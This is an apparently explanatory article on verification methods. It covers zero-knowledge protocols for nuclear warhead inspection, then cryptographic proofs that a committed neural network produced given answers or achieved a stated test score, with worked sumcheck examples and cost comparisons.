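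The proof covers exact counts, but neutron counts vary. If the inspector accepts two totals that are only close, the difference between them still leaks. The host must also either know the counts in advance or handle the detectors after the exposure, when it could tamper with them. Fisch, Freund and Naor acknowledge in a follow-up paper, *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, that their earlier work gave no general method for proving any physical property.

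### What is proved and what is assumed

Under the later Princeton protocol, the inspector's data have the same distribution for every genuine warhead, whatever its design. Philippe and colleagues call this perfect zero knowledge. Because even two objects built from the same blueprint are never identical, they also define "statistical" zero knowledge, in which the distributions differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. The mathematical argument is sound, but it assumes correct preloads, exact alignment and the agreed dose of neutrons.

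The MIT inspector, by contrast, takes home data that depend on the warhead, and the secret is safe only as long as nobody can unscramble them. Kemp and colleagues described their hash as "provably secure", but the group claimed less in later papers. Vavrek and colleagues say that the protocol is not zero-knowledge and identify a possible leak. An isotope absorbs at several energies, and each energy gives the inspector another equation with the same unknowns, D and X. With enough equations, the inspector might solve for both.

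Their remedy is for the host to put extra plates of warhead material in the beam. The inspector could then learn at most the combined thickness of the warhead and the plates, which is only an upper limit for the warhead. They left the plates out of the experiment to keep the signal strong, so it did not test this protection. The signal between the characteristic energies might also carry information. It looked uninformative in the experiment, but Vavrek and colleagues call a thorough analysis a vital next step.

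In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a neutron design that came closer to the Princeton idea, with a mask shaped to complement the warhead. They described it as amounting to a physical zero-knowledge proof. Engel and Danagoulian's 2019 experiment replaced the mask with a plain filter, and they don't claim that it amounts to a zero-knowledge proof. They aim to protect most of the useful information but not necessarily all of it. In their simulations, an inspector could conclude only that the mass of the plutonium core was between zero and well above the critical mass, the amount needed for a chain reaction. This is good evidence that the filter works against the methods of analysis they considered, but someone may find a better method.

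### Where does the reference come from?

Like the Princeton protocol, the MIT designs work only if the reference is a real warhead. Vavrek and colleagues say this holds for any system that uses a template.

The usual way to get a genuine reference weapon, also used in the Princeton steps, is to choose one at random from deployed weapons. In Engel and Danagoulian's protocol, the inspectors arrive at the missile base unannounced. A state would take a large risk by keeping fakes on the missiles it relied on for deterrence. The two sides then escort the weapon to the inspection site under seals that are very hard to copy, such as tags containing a random pattern of reflective particles. American and European laboratories have practised these procedures.

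This replaces a physics problem with a custody problem. To reuse the reference, inspectors must be sure that nobody has tampered with it between uses. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) singled out this burden in its review of the Princeton protocol. Vavrek and colleagues think a complete solution will require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile, and they leave the question open.

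Genuine warheads also differ slightly from one another, whereas two copies of a model's weights have the same digital fingerprint. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that age differences of less than ten years between plutonium cores should not cause false alarms. They expect the same for size differences of less than a millimetre, but only people with access to classified production data can say how much real cores vary.

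### Who checks the equipment?

Once the host preloads a Princeton detector, it contains a secret. Marleau and Krentz-Wee point out in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the inspector can then no longer examine the detector, even though a dishonest host might swap or alter it at that stage.

One reply is to make each detector impossible to copy, as in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*. The inspector first records how a detector scatters laser light from many positions and angles. The inspector then picks some of these settings at random, and the host must reproduce the recorded patterns. The check assumes that any tampering would change the response to at least one setting.

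Marleau's group at Sandia removed the preload. Its system, CONFIDANTE, places two objects on opposite sides of a detector inside a rotating cylinder. The pattern of holes on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of that on the other. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel and the detector gives a steady reading. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017) describes a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which the signals from two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres cancelled and those from two different objects did not. But the inspector sees the data live, so a slight misalignment could reveal an object's outline. Vavrek and colleagues add that the system had not been tested against a fake that gives off neutrons in a similar pattern.

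The MIT design needs electronics to record its data, which again raises the concerns about sealed boxes. Engel and Danagoulian propose that the inspector supply several copies of the equipment and the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, the chance that two rigged ones would both survive is 1 in 45. That figure somewhat understates the risk, since a single rigged copy would have a 1 in 5 chance of surviving.

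*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes electronics that are easier to inspect. The circuit has no software or programmable microchips. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, large enough to X-ray or test one by one, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A row of lights shows how many neutrons arrived during time windows the parties agreed on beforehand. A host or inspector could still plant a bad component, and the team has not yet worked out how to certify the circuit or the detector, cables and power supply around it.

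### What repeated measurements give away

Measuring from several angles makes cheating harder but gives the inspector more to work with. Suppose the host uses the same foil for two angles, at which the beam passes through thicknesses D₁ and D₂ of an isotope. When the inspector divides one reading by the other, the unknown foil cancels out:

> R₁ / R₂ = e^(−μ(D₁ − D₂))

The inspector now knows how much the thickness changes from one angle to the other, and with enough angles could begin to reconstruct the shape. Engel and Danagoulian therefore have the host change the filter for every new angle, but use the same filter for both objects being compared at that angle. Each measurement then adds a new unknown as well as an equation. This works only if the filters are unrelated, and the host has to make and guard a new secret filter for every angle.

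Kowitt and colleagues limit information leakage by recording less data. Their inspector sees only two counts, one at an energy where the isotope absorbs strongly and one at an energy where it does not, instead of the full spectrum. They still use a secret foil, because even two counts can reveal something about the object.

### How close is any of this to a real warhead?

Kowitt and colleagues tested their circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, using highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of six standard deviations. Measurements of the genuine item on two days agreed. The team based this result on days when the neutron source was steady; at other times its output had varied by more than 15%. They had no plutonium to test, and they have not yet tried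 the circuit on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

Published experiments have moved from aluminium and steel to uranium and plutonium compounds, but they still use simple plates, blocks and hemispheres, and none has used a warhead. In 2017 Marleau hoped to take CONFIDANTE to Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons.

Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* explores using neural networks on encrypted data, and describes the search for an optimal protocol as unfinished after decades.

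No treaty requires any of these methods. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

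## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a neural network's output work?

An AI model consists of numbers, so a developer can prove facts about it by calculation alone, without the neutron beam and reference object used to inspect a warhead. In the basic case, the developer proves that the committed weights W produce the answer y to a single question x, or y = f(x, W).

Most provers go through roughly the same steps:

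1. Round the model to integers, and rewrite each layer as arithmetic in a finite field plus some lookups in tables.
2. Commit to the weights, once.
3. Run the rounded model on the question and record every intermediate value.
4. Prove that each layer's recorded output follows from its input and the committed weights.
5. Turn the exchange between prover and verifier into a single message that anyone can check.

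### Rounding the model

A proof needs a function with exactly one right answer for each input, but neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on proofs for models with public weights, points out that a tiny difference can change which token a language model picks, which then changes every later token.

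The prover therefore quantizes the model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al., 2025) represents a real number x by an integer q, where x = S(q − z), S is a scale and z is a fixed offset. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.52 becomes 152. Their product, 5,624, is in units of 0.0001, so the prover divides it by 100 and rounds to 56, which represents 0.56. Without this rescaling, the numbers would grow with every multiplication.

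The prover then treats these integers as elements of a finite field, usually the integers modulo a large prime p. These numbers wrap around after p − 1, as hours do on a clock. The checks described below work because two different polynomials over a field rarely agree at a random point. But a dishonest prover could exploit the wraparound. If p were 101, for example, a check would accept 19 as the sum of 60 and 60, because 120 and 19 are equal modulo 101.

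One way to prevent wraparound is to use a field too large for any number in the model to exceed. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), an early proof system for large language models, uses a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. Solberg uses a prime p of about 2³¹, because computers handle small numbers much faster. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹, so Solberg has to show that both sides of every relation in the proof stay below p.

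Rounding changes the model slightly. Sun and colleagues round in fine steps, which raised the perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model only from 6.520 to 6.528. Solberg's coarser rounding raised the perplexity of a 32-billion-parameter model by 8.3%, and the rounded model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Rounding affected test scores less, with the rounded versions of two newer models scoring within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares nine language models and finds that coarse rounding of the intermediate values does more harm than coarse rounding of the weights.

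In the running example, a loss of 1.6 points is eight questions out of 500, so a model that answers 480 correctly in its original form could score 472 after rounding and fail. The proof certifies the rounded model's answers, so the developer would ideally serve that version to customers too, as Solberg envisions. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that commercial services run floating-point models, so a proof about an integer "surrogate" does not cover what customers receive.

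### Committing to the weights and recording the run

Provers fix the weights with a polynomial commitment, a kind of fingerprint that represents the weights as a polynomial. The prover can later prove the polynomial's value at any chosen point without revealing the rest. An ordinary fingerprint also fixes the weights, but the verifier would have to see all of them to use it in a calculation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two main ways to build a commitment. Hash-based commitments put an encoded copy of the data into a tree of fingerprints, in which each fingerprint is computed from the ones below it. Elliptic-curve commitments compute a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which adding points is easy but working back from the sum to what was added is infeasible.

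The developer makes the commitment once and reuses it for every question. For 13-billion-parameter models, the commitments of Sun and colleagues are 10 or 11 megabytes. If the model's weights are public, a plain hash tree is enough, and anyone can recompute it. If they are secret, the prover mixes in random numbers so that nobody can test guesses about the weights, though this protection can have limits. Solberg notes that one hiding commitment in FlashProve, a system introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

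The prover then runs the rounded model and records every intermediate value. The witness, the secret data that the proof is about, includes both these values and the weights, and the values soon outnumber the weights. When Solberg's prover runs one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with about 32 billion weights, it records roughly 600 billion numbers.

Recording the results helps because checking a result is often easier than computing it. Suppose a layer has to divide 17 by 5 and round to the nearest integer, and the prover has recorded 3. That is correct if 2.5 ≤ 17/5 < 3.5. Multiplying by 10 turns this into 25 ≤ 34 < 35, so the verifier can check two inequalities instead of doing a division. Qu and colleagues call a recorded result like this "advice" and use the same idea for square roots. They report that some earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of relations to prove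 a single operation of this kind.

### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum with very little adding by the verifier.

Take f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab. The prover claims that the values of f add up to 11 when a and b each range over 0 and 1. This is true, since f(0, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 3, f(1, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 6. The protocol runs as follows:

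1. The prover adds up over b only and leaves a as a variable X. This gives f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = 5X + 3, and the prover sends this line.
2. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 8 = 11. The verifier then picks a random number, say 4, and computes 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. The prover now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends f(4, Y) = 8 + 7Y.
4. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23, picks another random number, say 2, and computes 8 + 7 × 2 = 22.
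5. The verifier works out f(4, 2) directly: 8 + 6 + 8 = 22. The two numbers match, so the verifier accepts.

Each round removes one variable, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. A billion terms take about 30.

Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 12. The correct line, 5X + 3, would fail at once because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover has to send a different line, such as 6X + 3, whose values are 3 and 9. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 4, the false line gives 27 where the true value is 23, so the prover has to send another false line in the next round. It might send 8 + 11Y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27. When the verifier picks 2, this line gives 30, but f(4, 2) is 22, so the verifier rejects.

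The cheat escapes only if the verifier happens to pick a point where a false line meets the true one. In this example, each round has at most one such point. With a field of 101 elements, the chance of escaping over two rounds is at most about 2%. With 2²⁵⁴ elements, it is about 1 in 10⁷⁶. Solberg's prime is too small to give enough protection by itself, so the verifier draws its random numbers from a larger field built on top of it, with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

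### From sums to matrices

The function f in the example is really a table in disguise. The table has four entries, 0, 3, 2 and 6, and f is the only polynomial that gives these values at the four corners without squaring a or b. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of the table. At other points, it blends the entries together:

> f(4, 2) = 3 × f(0, 0) − 6 × f(0, 1) − 4 × f(1, 0) + 8 × f(1, 1) = 0 − 18 − 8 + 48 = 22

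Changing any one entry would change this number. Even in a table with billions of entries, changing one would change the blended value at nearly every point, so a verifier can test the table for errors by checking that value at a single random point.

To prove that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the prover turns all three into such polynomials. The verifier picks random values u and v in place of a row number and a column number, and the claim becomes a single sum:

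> C(u, v) = A(u, 1) × B(1, v) + A(u, 2) × B(2, v) + … + A(u, n) × B(n, v)

In the protocol, strings of binary digits replace the numbers 1 to n. If even one entry of C is wrong, this equation almost certainly fails. The prover and verifier run sumcheck on it, which takes 12 rounds when n is 4,096. The prover sends quadratics instead of lines because each term multiplies two polynomials. Two different quadratics can meet at two points, so a cheating prover's chance of success is slightly higher but still negligible.

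At the end, the verifier needs the value of A at one point and the value of B at one point. If B holds the weights of a layer, the prover supplies B's value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. A usually holds the output of the previous layer, so the prover's next step is to prove that A's value is correct for that layer. The proof works backwards, layer by layer, from the answer until it reaches the question, which the verifier already has.

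The method also saves the prover a lot of work. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. According to Sun and colleagues, the prover's extra work grows only with the number of entries in A and B, which is about 34 million here.

### Tables for everything else

Between matrix products, a network applies functions, such as exponentials, that do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. It also has to round numbers. Provers handle both operations with lookup arguments, in which the prover and verifier agree on a public table and the prover shows that every value in a secret list appears in it.

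The lookup argument in zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues call tlookup, relies on an identity between fractions. Suppose the table holds 0, 1 and 2, and the secret list is 1, 1, 2. The prover counts how often the list uses each table entry, which is zero times, twice and once, and commits to these counts. The claim is then

> 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+2) = 0/(X+0) + 2/(X+1) + 1/(X+2)

If the secret list contained a 5, the left side would include 1/(X+5), and nothing on the right could match it. The verifier picks a random X, and sumcheck proves that the two sides are equal there. For the rounding example, the table would hold the numbers from 0 up to some limit, and the prover would show that 34 − 25 and 34 − 34 both appear in it. (The second difference shows that 34 is below 35.)

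The table for a function such as an exponential lists inputs next to their outputs. The verifier picks a random number α after the prover has committed to its values, and each pair becomes the single number input + α × output. A prover who pairs an input with the wrong output gets a number that is almost certainly not in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows. The average error for GELU, a function common in language models, is 0.026%.

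In arithmetic modulo p, adding p copies of 1/(X+5) gives zero, so a false value that the prover used exactly p times would vanish from the equation. This could happen in Solberg's longest runs, which need about 700 billion lookups, because the field is small (p is about 2 billion). The prover therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most about a billion and counts the table entries separately for each batch.

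### Why attention needs special treatment

Attention is the step in which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model gives every pair of tokens a score, then applies a function called softmax to each row of scores. Softmax turns the row into positive fractions that add up to 1:

> fractionᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Each fraction depends on the entire row, so a table would have to list every possible row. A row of just two 16-bit scores has about 4 billion possible combinations, and Sun and colleagues tested their system on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

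Their solution, zkAttn, avoids the division. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the fractions unchanged, so the prover chooses a number that makes the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to 1. This leaves only one exponential per score to compute. For a row with the scores 1 and 0, the number is about 1.313. The shifted scores are −0.313 and −1.313, and their exponentials are 0.731 and 0.269.

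The verifier checks that the row adds up to 1, because 1.313 is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and would be awkward to prove directly. If the prover had subtracted 1.2, the exponentials would be 0.819 and 0.301, which add up to 1.12, and the proof would fail.

The shifted scores still cover too wide a range for one table, so the prover splits each score into digits. For example, e^(−3.47) = e^(−3) × e^(−0.4) × e^(−0.07). Three tables with ten rows each can then replace one table with 1,000 rows. The real system uses five "digits", each with 65,536 possible values. The three lowest barely affect the result, so the prover treats their exponentials as 1. The two highest represent the score to a precision of 1/65,536, and each has its own table of exponentials.

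Because of this rounding, the rows cannot add up to exactly 1, so the verifier has to accept sums within a small margin. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, similar to that of ordinary half-precision arithmetic. Solberg criticises both zkLLM and zkGPT for not fixing an exact integer result, and designed Sable so that every step has only one acceptable output. If the verifier allows a margin, a dishonest prover might be able to choose the rounding within it that favours the correct answer when two answers nearly tie.

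### Proving without a live verifier

Sumcheck as described needs a verifier to pick random numbers during the proof, so the inspector would have to stay online throughout. Like the reporter in the cave, the inspector also could not convince anyone else afterwards.

The standard remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover computes each "random" number by hashing everything sent so far, including the commitments. In the example above, the number 4 would come from a hash of the claimed total and the line 5X + 3. A prover who changes the line to cheat also changes the number, and cannot predict the new one. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the proof. Qu and colleagues' proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is 101 kilobytes.

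But the prover can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. A cheat with a 2% chance of success would need only about 50 tries on average, so the chance of success per try has to be far smaller than in a live exchange. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, or about 1 in 10³¹.

### Hiding the weights

Plain sumcheck is sound but leaks information about secret values. Suppose the table with entries 0, 3, 2 and 6 holds secret weights. From the line 5X + 3, the verifier learns that f(0, 0) + f(0, 1) = 3 and f(1, 0) + f(1, 1) = 8. From the line 8 + 7Y, it learns that f(4, 0) = 8. If a second proof uses the random number 5 instead of 4, the verifier also learns that f(5, 0) = 10. Since f(X, 0) is a straight line, it must be 2X, so f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 0) = 2. Subtracting these from 3 and 8 gives the other two entries, so the verifier knows the whole table after two proofs.

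A real model has far more entries, so it needs more proofs. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs of this kind would expose a closed model's weights. A 500-question test would need far fewer, but a service that proved every answer to its customers would soon exceed that number.

To stop the leak, the prover secretly picks a random polynomial to mask f before the protocol starts, say m(a, b) = 7 + 5a + 9b, whose four values add up to 56. It commits to m and announces the total, 56. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 3, and the two sides run sumcheck on f + 3m, whose total should be 11 + 168 = 179. The prover's first message is 35X + 72. The verifier can check that the line's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up correctly, 72 + 107 = 179, but cannot tell how much of the line comes from f.

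The multiplier guards against cheating, because a prover who lied about both totals would need the two errors to cancel under a multiplier it could not predict. The prover picks a new mask for every proof. It also has to mask the values it reveals at the end, since f(4, 2) = 22 would reveal information about the table.

A proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the weights could have produced a convincing imitation of its messages. Masks and hiding commitments make this possible. Sun and colleagues prove that zkLLM is zero-knowledge, assuming the verifier follows the protocol. Qu and colleagues say that zkGPT can incorporate masks, so their published measurements may have been made without them.

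### Three ways to build a prover

The earliest tools for language models were compilers. ZKML and EZKL translate a model into a circuit, a long list of elementary equations, for a general-purpose proof system called Halo2. *ZKTorch* (2025) breaks a model in ONNX, a common file format, into standard blocks that cover 61 types of layer, then merges the proofs of the blocks into one. Compilers let developers handle many kinds of model without designing any cryptography, but a general-purpose system makes little use of the structure of a neural network. When Wang tested EZKL on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, the machine ran out of memory before the models reached the size of the smallest GPT-2.

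A compiler can gain some of sumcheck's efficiency. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes a circuit-based system that checks a whole matrix product by testing one polynomial identity at a random point. The prover splits large matrices into small pieces, proves each piece and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. Checking that final proof verifies all the others. The system targets DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

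Sumcheck-based provers such as zkLLM and zkGPT use a specialized protocol for each type of layer. Xia and colleagues put most provers for large models in this group. Proving matrix products this way takes little computation, but new types of layer need new protocols. For example, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) had to handle different forms of attention and normalization for GPT-2 and for Google's Gemma 3.

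Language models write one token at a time, and proving each step separately would mean proving the growing text over and over. DeepProve avoids this by proving a single pass over the finished text, in which the model predicts the next token at every position. The prover then only has to show that each prediction matches the token that follows. Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to prove complete answers efficiently. They say zkGPT covered only part of the calculation for a single token and zkLLM covered only certain components, but Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM as covering the entire inference process.

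NanoZK, a third approach, gives each layer its own proofs. To stop a prover from combining layers from unrelated runs, each proof includes a fingerprint of the layer's input and another of its output. Each layer's output fingerprint must match the next layer's input fingerprint. Each layer must also match the published commitment to the weights. Several computers can work on different layers at once, and none needs enough memory for the whole model. For a 12-layer model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes.

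The errors of the separate proofs add up, but Wang calculates a total of only about 3 in 10³⁷ for 32 layers. An auditor could save time by checking only the most influential layers, but a developer who guessed which layers would go unchecked could cheat in those. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, so the figures for GPT-2, which has a width of 768, are projections.

Newer systems mix these approaches. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) prepares reusable proofs for single operations and assembles them into proofs for different models. FlashProve combines integer arithmetic and tables with hash-based commitments, and hides the weights. Anthropic's researchers have run it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model in the zkLLM experiments.

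### What the verifier can still see

None of these methods hides everything about a model, and some hide more than others.

| System | Hidden from the verifier | Visible to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (Sun and colleagues) | Weights and intermediate values | Architecture, question and answer |
| zkGPT with masks (Qu and colleagues) | Weights and intermediate values | Architecture, question and answer |
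| NanoZK (Wang) | Weights, intermediate values and, if wanted, the question | Answer and number of layers |
| Sable (Solberg) | Nothing reliably | Architecture, question, answer and some information about the weights |

The architecture is usually public because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof is about. Even if the architecture were not described, the proof would reveal much about it. For example, twelve rounds of sumcheck for a matrix product indicate that a matrix has between 2,049 and 4,096 columns. Sun and colleagues did not consider this a problem because they assumed that developers describe their architectures in technical reports.

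Song wants to hide much more, including the number of layers, their width and whether the model is a mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parts for each token). FlashProve-Next shows the public only upper limits on the model's size. But the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models, and Song has put off the harder task of hiding a model's type of architecture.

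A missing proof can also leak information. If a service runs a floating-point model but proves its answers with an integer version, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest developer then has no valid proof to give. Whether they disagree depends on the hidden intermediate values. Song argues that if proofs ever fail this way, someone who sends enough questions can learn something about the model from the failures.

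All these protections are for the developer. NanoZK can hide a question from an outside auditor, but not from the developer, who needs it to run the model.

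## How do proofs of single answers become a proof of a test score?

A proof of one answer covers only a small part of the developer's claim. The inspector also needs to know that the developer proved all 500 answers, that the same weights produced each one, and that the count of correct answers is right. In 2024, South and colleagues combined these checks into a "verifiable evaluation attestation", a package of proofs that one committed model achieved a stated score on a stated test. Their demonstration was the first to work for many kinds of model, from linear regression to a small language model.

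### Building the package

South and colleagues used EZKL, one of the compilers described above. For the running example, the steps would be:

1. The developer exports the model in the ONNX format, and EZKL turns it into a circuit. This produces a large proving key, which the developer needs to make proofs, and a small verification key, which the inspector needs to check them.
2. The developer runs the model on all 500 questions in the ordinary way and saves the answers.
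3. For each question, the developer makes a proof that the secret weights turn that question into that answer. Every proof includes the fingerprint H(W).
4. The developer packages the 500 proofs and publishes the result.

If the package contains the separate proofs, the inspector checks each one, then compares the 500 fingerprints with the published h and the questions with the agreed list. This prevents the developer from leaving out questions the model got wrong or using a better model for the hard ones.

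This kind of proof system requires some trust in its setup. Someone has to compute its public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The usual safeguard is a ceremony in which many people each contribute randomness. The parameters are safe if even one contributor destroys their share. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, used parameters from a ceremony with more than 75 participants. They also point to an alternative type of commitment that needs no ceremony.

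South and colleagues separate running the model from proving its answers, a strategy they call "predict, then prove". An ordinary run produces the data that the proof needs with almost no extra computation, so the proof can follow seconds or days later. A language model can write all its answers at normal speed while other computers work on the proofs in parallel. A commercial service can also answer its users at once, but they must trust the provider until the proof arrives. In high-risk uses, a customer might prefer to wait for the proof.

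### Three ways to package the proofs

The simplest package contains the 500 proofs and the verification key. Each proof shows its answer, so the inspector can mark the answers and add up the score. Such a package can be small. For a simple network that recognises handwritten digits, all the proofs and the key together took up less than 100 megabytes.

Suppose the model gets 480 of 500 questions right. With a plain bundle of proofs, the inspector sees which 20 it got wrong, and might notice that 15 of them are about chemistry. South and colleagues give a more serious example from face recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much better results for white and male faces than for others. Developers may object to the bundle because it reveals such weaknesses, and because they fear it could help others copy their models.

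The developer can also make one more proof that all 500 proofs are valid. A verifier then checks this aggregated proof instead of all 500, but the answers remain visible and making the extra proof can take a lot of computation. South and colleagues think aggregation makes sense mainly for posting results to a blockchain.

To hide the answers, the developer needs a custom version of that further proof, in which the model's answers are secret inputs and the accepted answers are public. It checks all 500 proofs, confirms that they all have the same fingerprint, compares each answer with the accepted one and outputs only the number of matches.

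| Package | What the inspector receives | What else the inspector can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bundle | 500 proofs, each with its answer | Which 20 answers were wrong, and any pattern in them |
| Aggregated proof | One proof with all 500 answers | The same |
| Custom score proof | One proof and the number 480 | Nothing about individual answers |

The custom proof moves the marking into the developer's software, so the inspector has to audit that software. If a bug counted blank answers as correct, the score would be wrong even though the proof was valid. A different scoring rule also needs a new circuit. If someone later suspects a bias that the total hides, the developer has to make another attestation, which South and colleagues expect to take as much computation as the first.

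### What the first attestations cost

South and colleagues measured the cost of one proof for models of several types.

| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 KB |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small convolutional network, for images | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of network for sequences | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
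| Decoder that generates images of faces | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Each nanoGPT proof covered a single token. At the same speed, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take 16 days, and checking them would take about 22 minutes. The number of weights is a poor predictor of proving time. The image decoder had four times as many weights as nanoGPT, but its proof took about a twentieth of the time because the decoder performs fewer operations. South and colleagues found that the main limit on model size was the proving key, which has to fit in the computer's memory.

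These figures are out of date. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers ran FlashProve on a model about 1.6 million times as large as this nanoGPT. Even in 2024, much of the proving time came from using a general-purpose compiler. In 2021, Liu, Xie and Zhang had published zkCNN, a sumcheck-based system for proving the predictions and accuracy of convolutional networks. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove a prediction by VGG-16, an image network with about 15 million weights. VGG-16 has 60 times as many weights as nanoGPT, but the proof took about a thirtieth of the time.

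Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that zkCNN could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into fractions. An accuracy proof for an image classifier does not need it, because softmax never changes which label has the highest score.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

South and colleagues propose that users check whether they still get the tested model by challenging some of its answers. Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation. In a challenge, a user picks a question x and the answer y they received, and the provider has to prove that the weights with fingerprint h turn x into y. Users can choose answers at random, which makes challenges hard to anticipate, or pick ones that look suspicious.

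Passing a challenge shows that the tested model can produce the answer, but not that it gave the original answer. If a provider secretly serves a cheaper model and both models answer "Paris", the provider can pass by running the tested model afterwards. A challenge exposes the switch only where the two models disagree. If they disagree on one question in ten, twenty random challenges would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and fifty with a probability above 99%. If they disagreed less often, reaching the same probability would take more challenges.

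An honest provider could also fail verification, because rounding can change an answer and many language models choose tokens partly at random. South and colleagues therefore make the guarantee conditional on randomness and allow for some rounding error.

Someone also has to pay for the proofs. South and colleagues suggest that users pay for challenges and collect a reward of c/p if the provider fails, where c is the cost of a proof. They describe p as the probability of a random audit, but users break even on average only if p is the chance that a challenge exposes a cheat. If a proof costs $5 and one challenge in ten exposes a cheat, the reward would have to be $50.

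A dishonest user could challenge an answer that the provider never gave. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) prevents this by having the user sign each question and the provider sign each answer, so neither can later deny what it sent. For each exchange, the user sends an auditor a fingerprint of the question, the answer and some random numbers that the user and the provider generated together. The auditor learns nothing from the fingerprints, but can later pick some at random and require proofs that the committed model gave the corresponding answers.

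The number of proofs doesn't have to grow with the number of users. If the provider used another model for 1% of its answers and the auditor could recognise those answers when checking them, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the service had answered a hundred thousand questions or a hundred million. The scheme assumes that the provider, the users and the auditor don't collude.

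*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which compares ways of auditing AI systems, likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand. It favours checking a sample for services that answer many questions, and secure enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

### Proofs about fairness and training

OATH is designed mainly to prove that a model treats two groups of people alike. One of its tests compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. If the test allows a gap of up to five percentage points, a bank's model passes when it approves 62% of one group's loan applications and 59% of the other's. The provider first proves that the committed model passes on data the provider chose. This proof is weak evidence by itself because the provider could choose flattering data. The later audit therefore repeats the test on real customers'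 applications. For an image network with 42.5 million weights, the audit takes 9.7 seconds per application on average.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate. It states a distance around the customer's data within which the model's decision does not depend on sensitive attributes such as race or sex. The method finds this distance by searching outwards from the customer's data for the nearest point at which the decision would change. Proving the exact distance would take a lot of computation, so the certificate gives a lower limit. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes.

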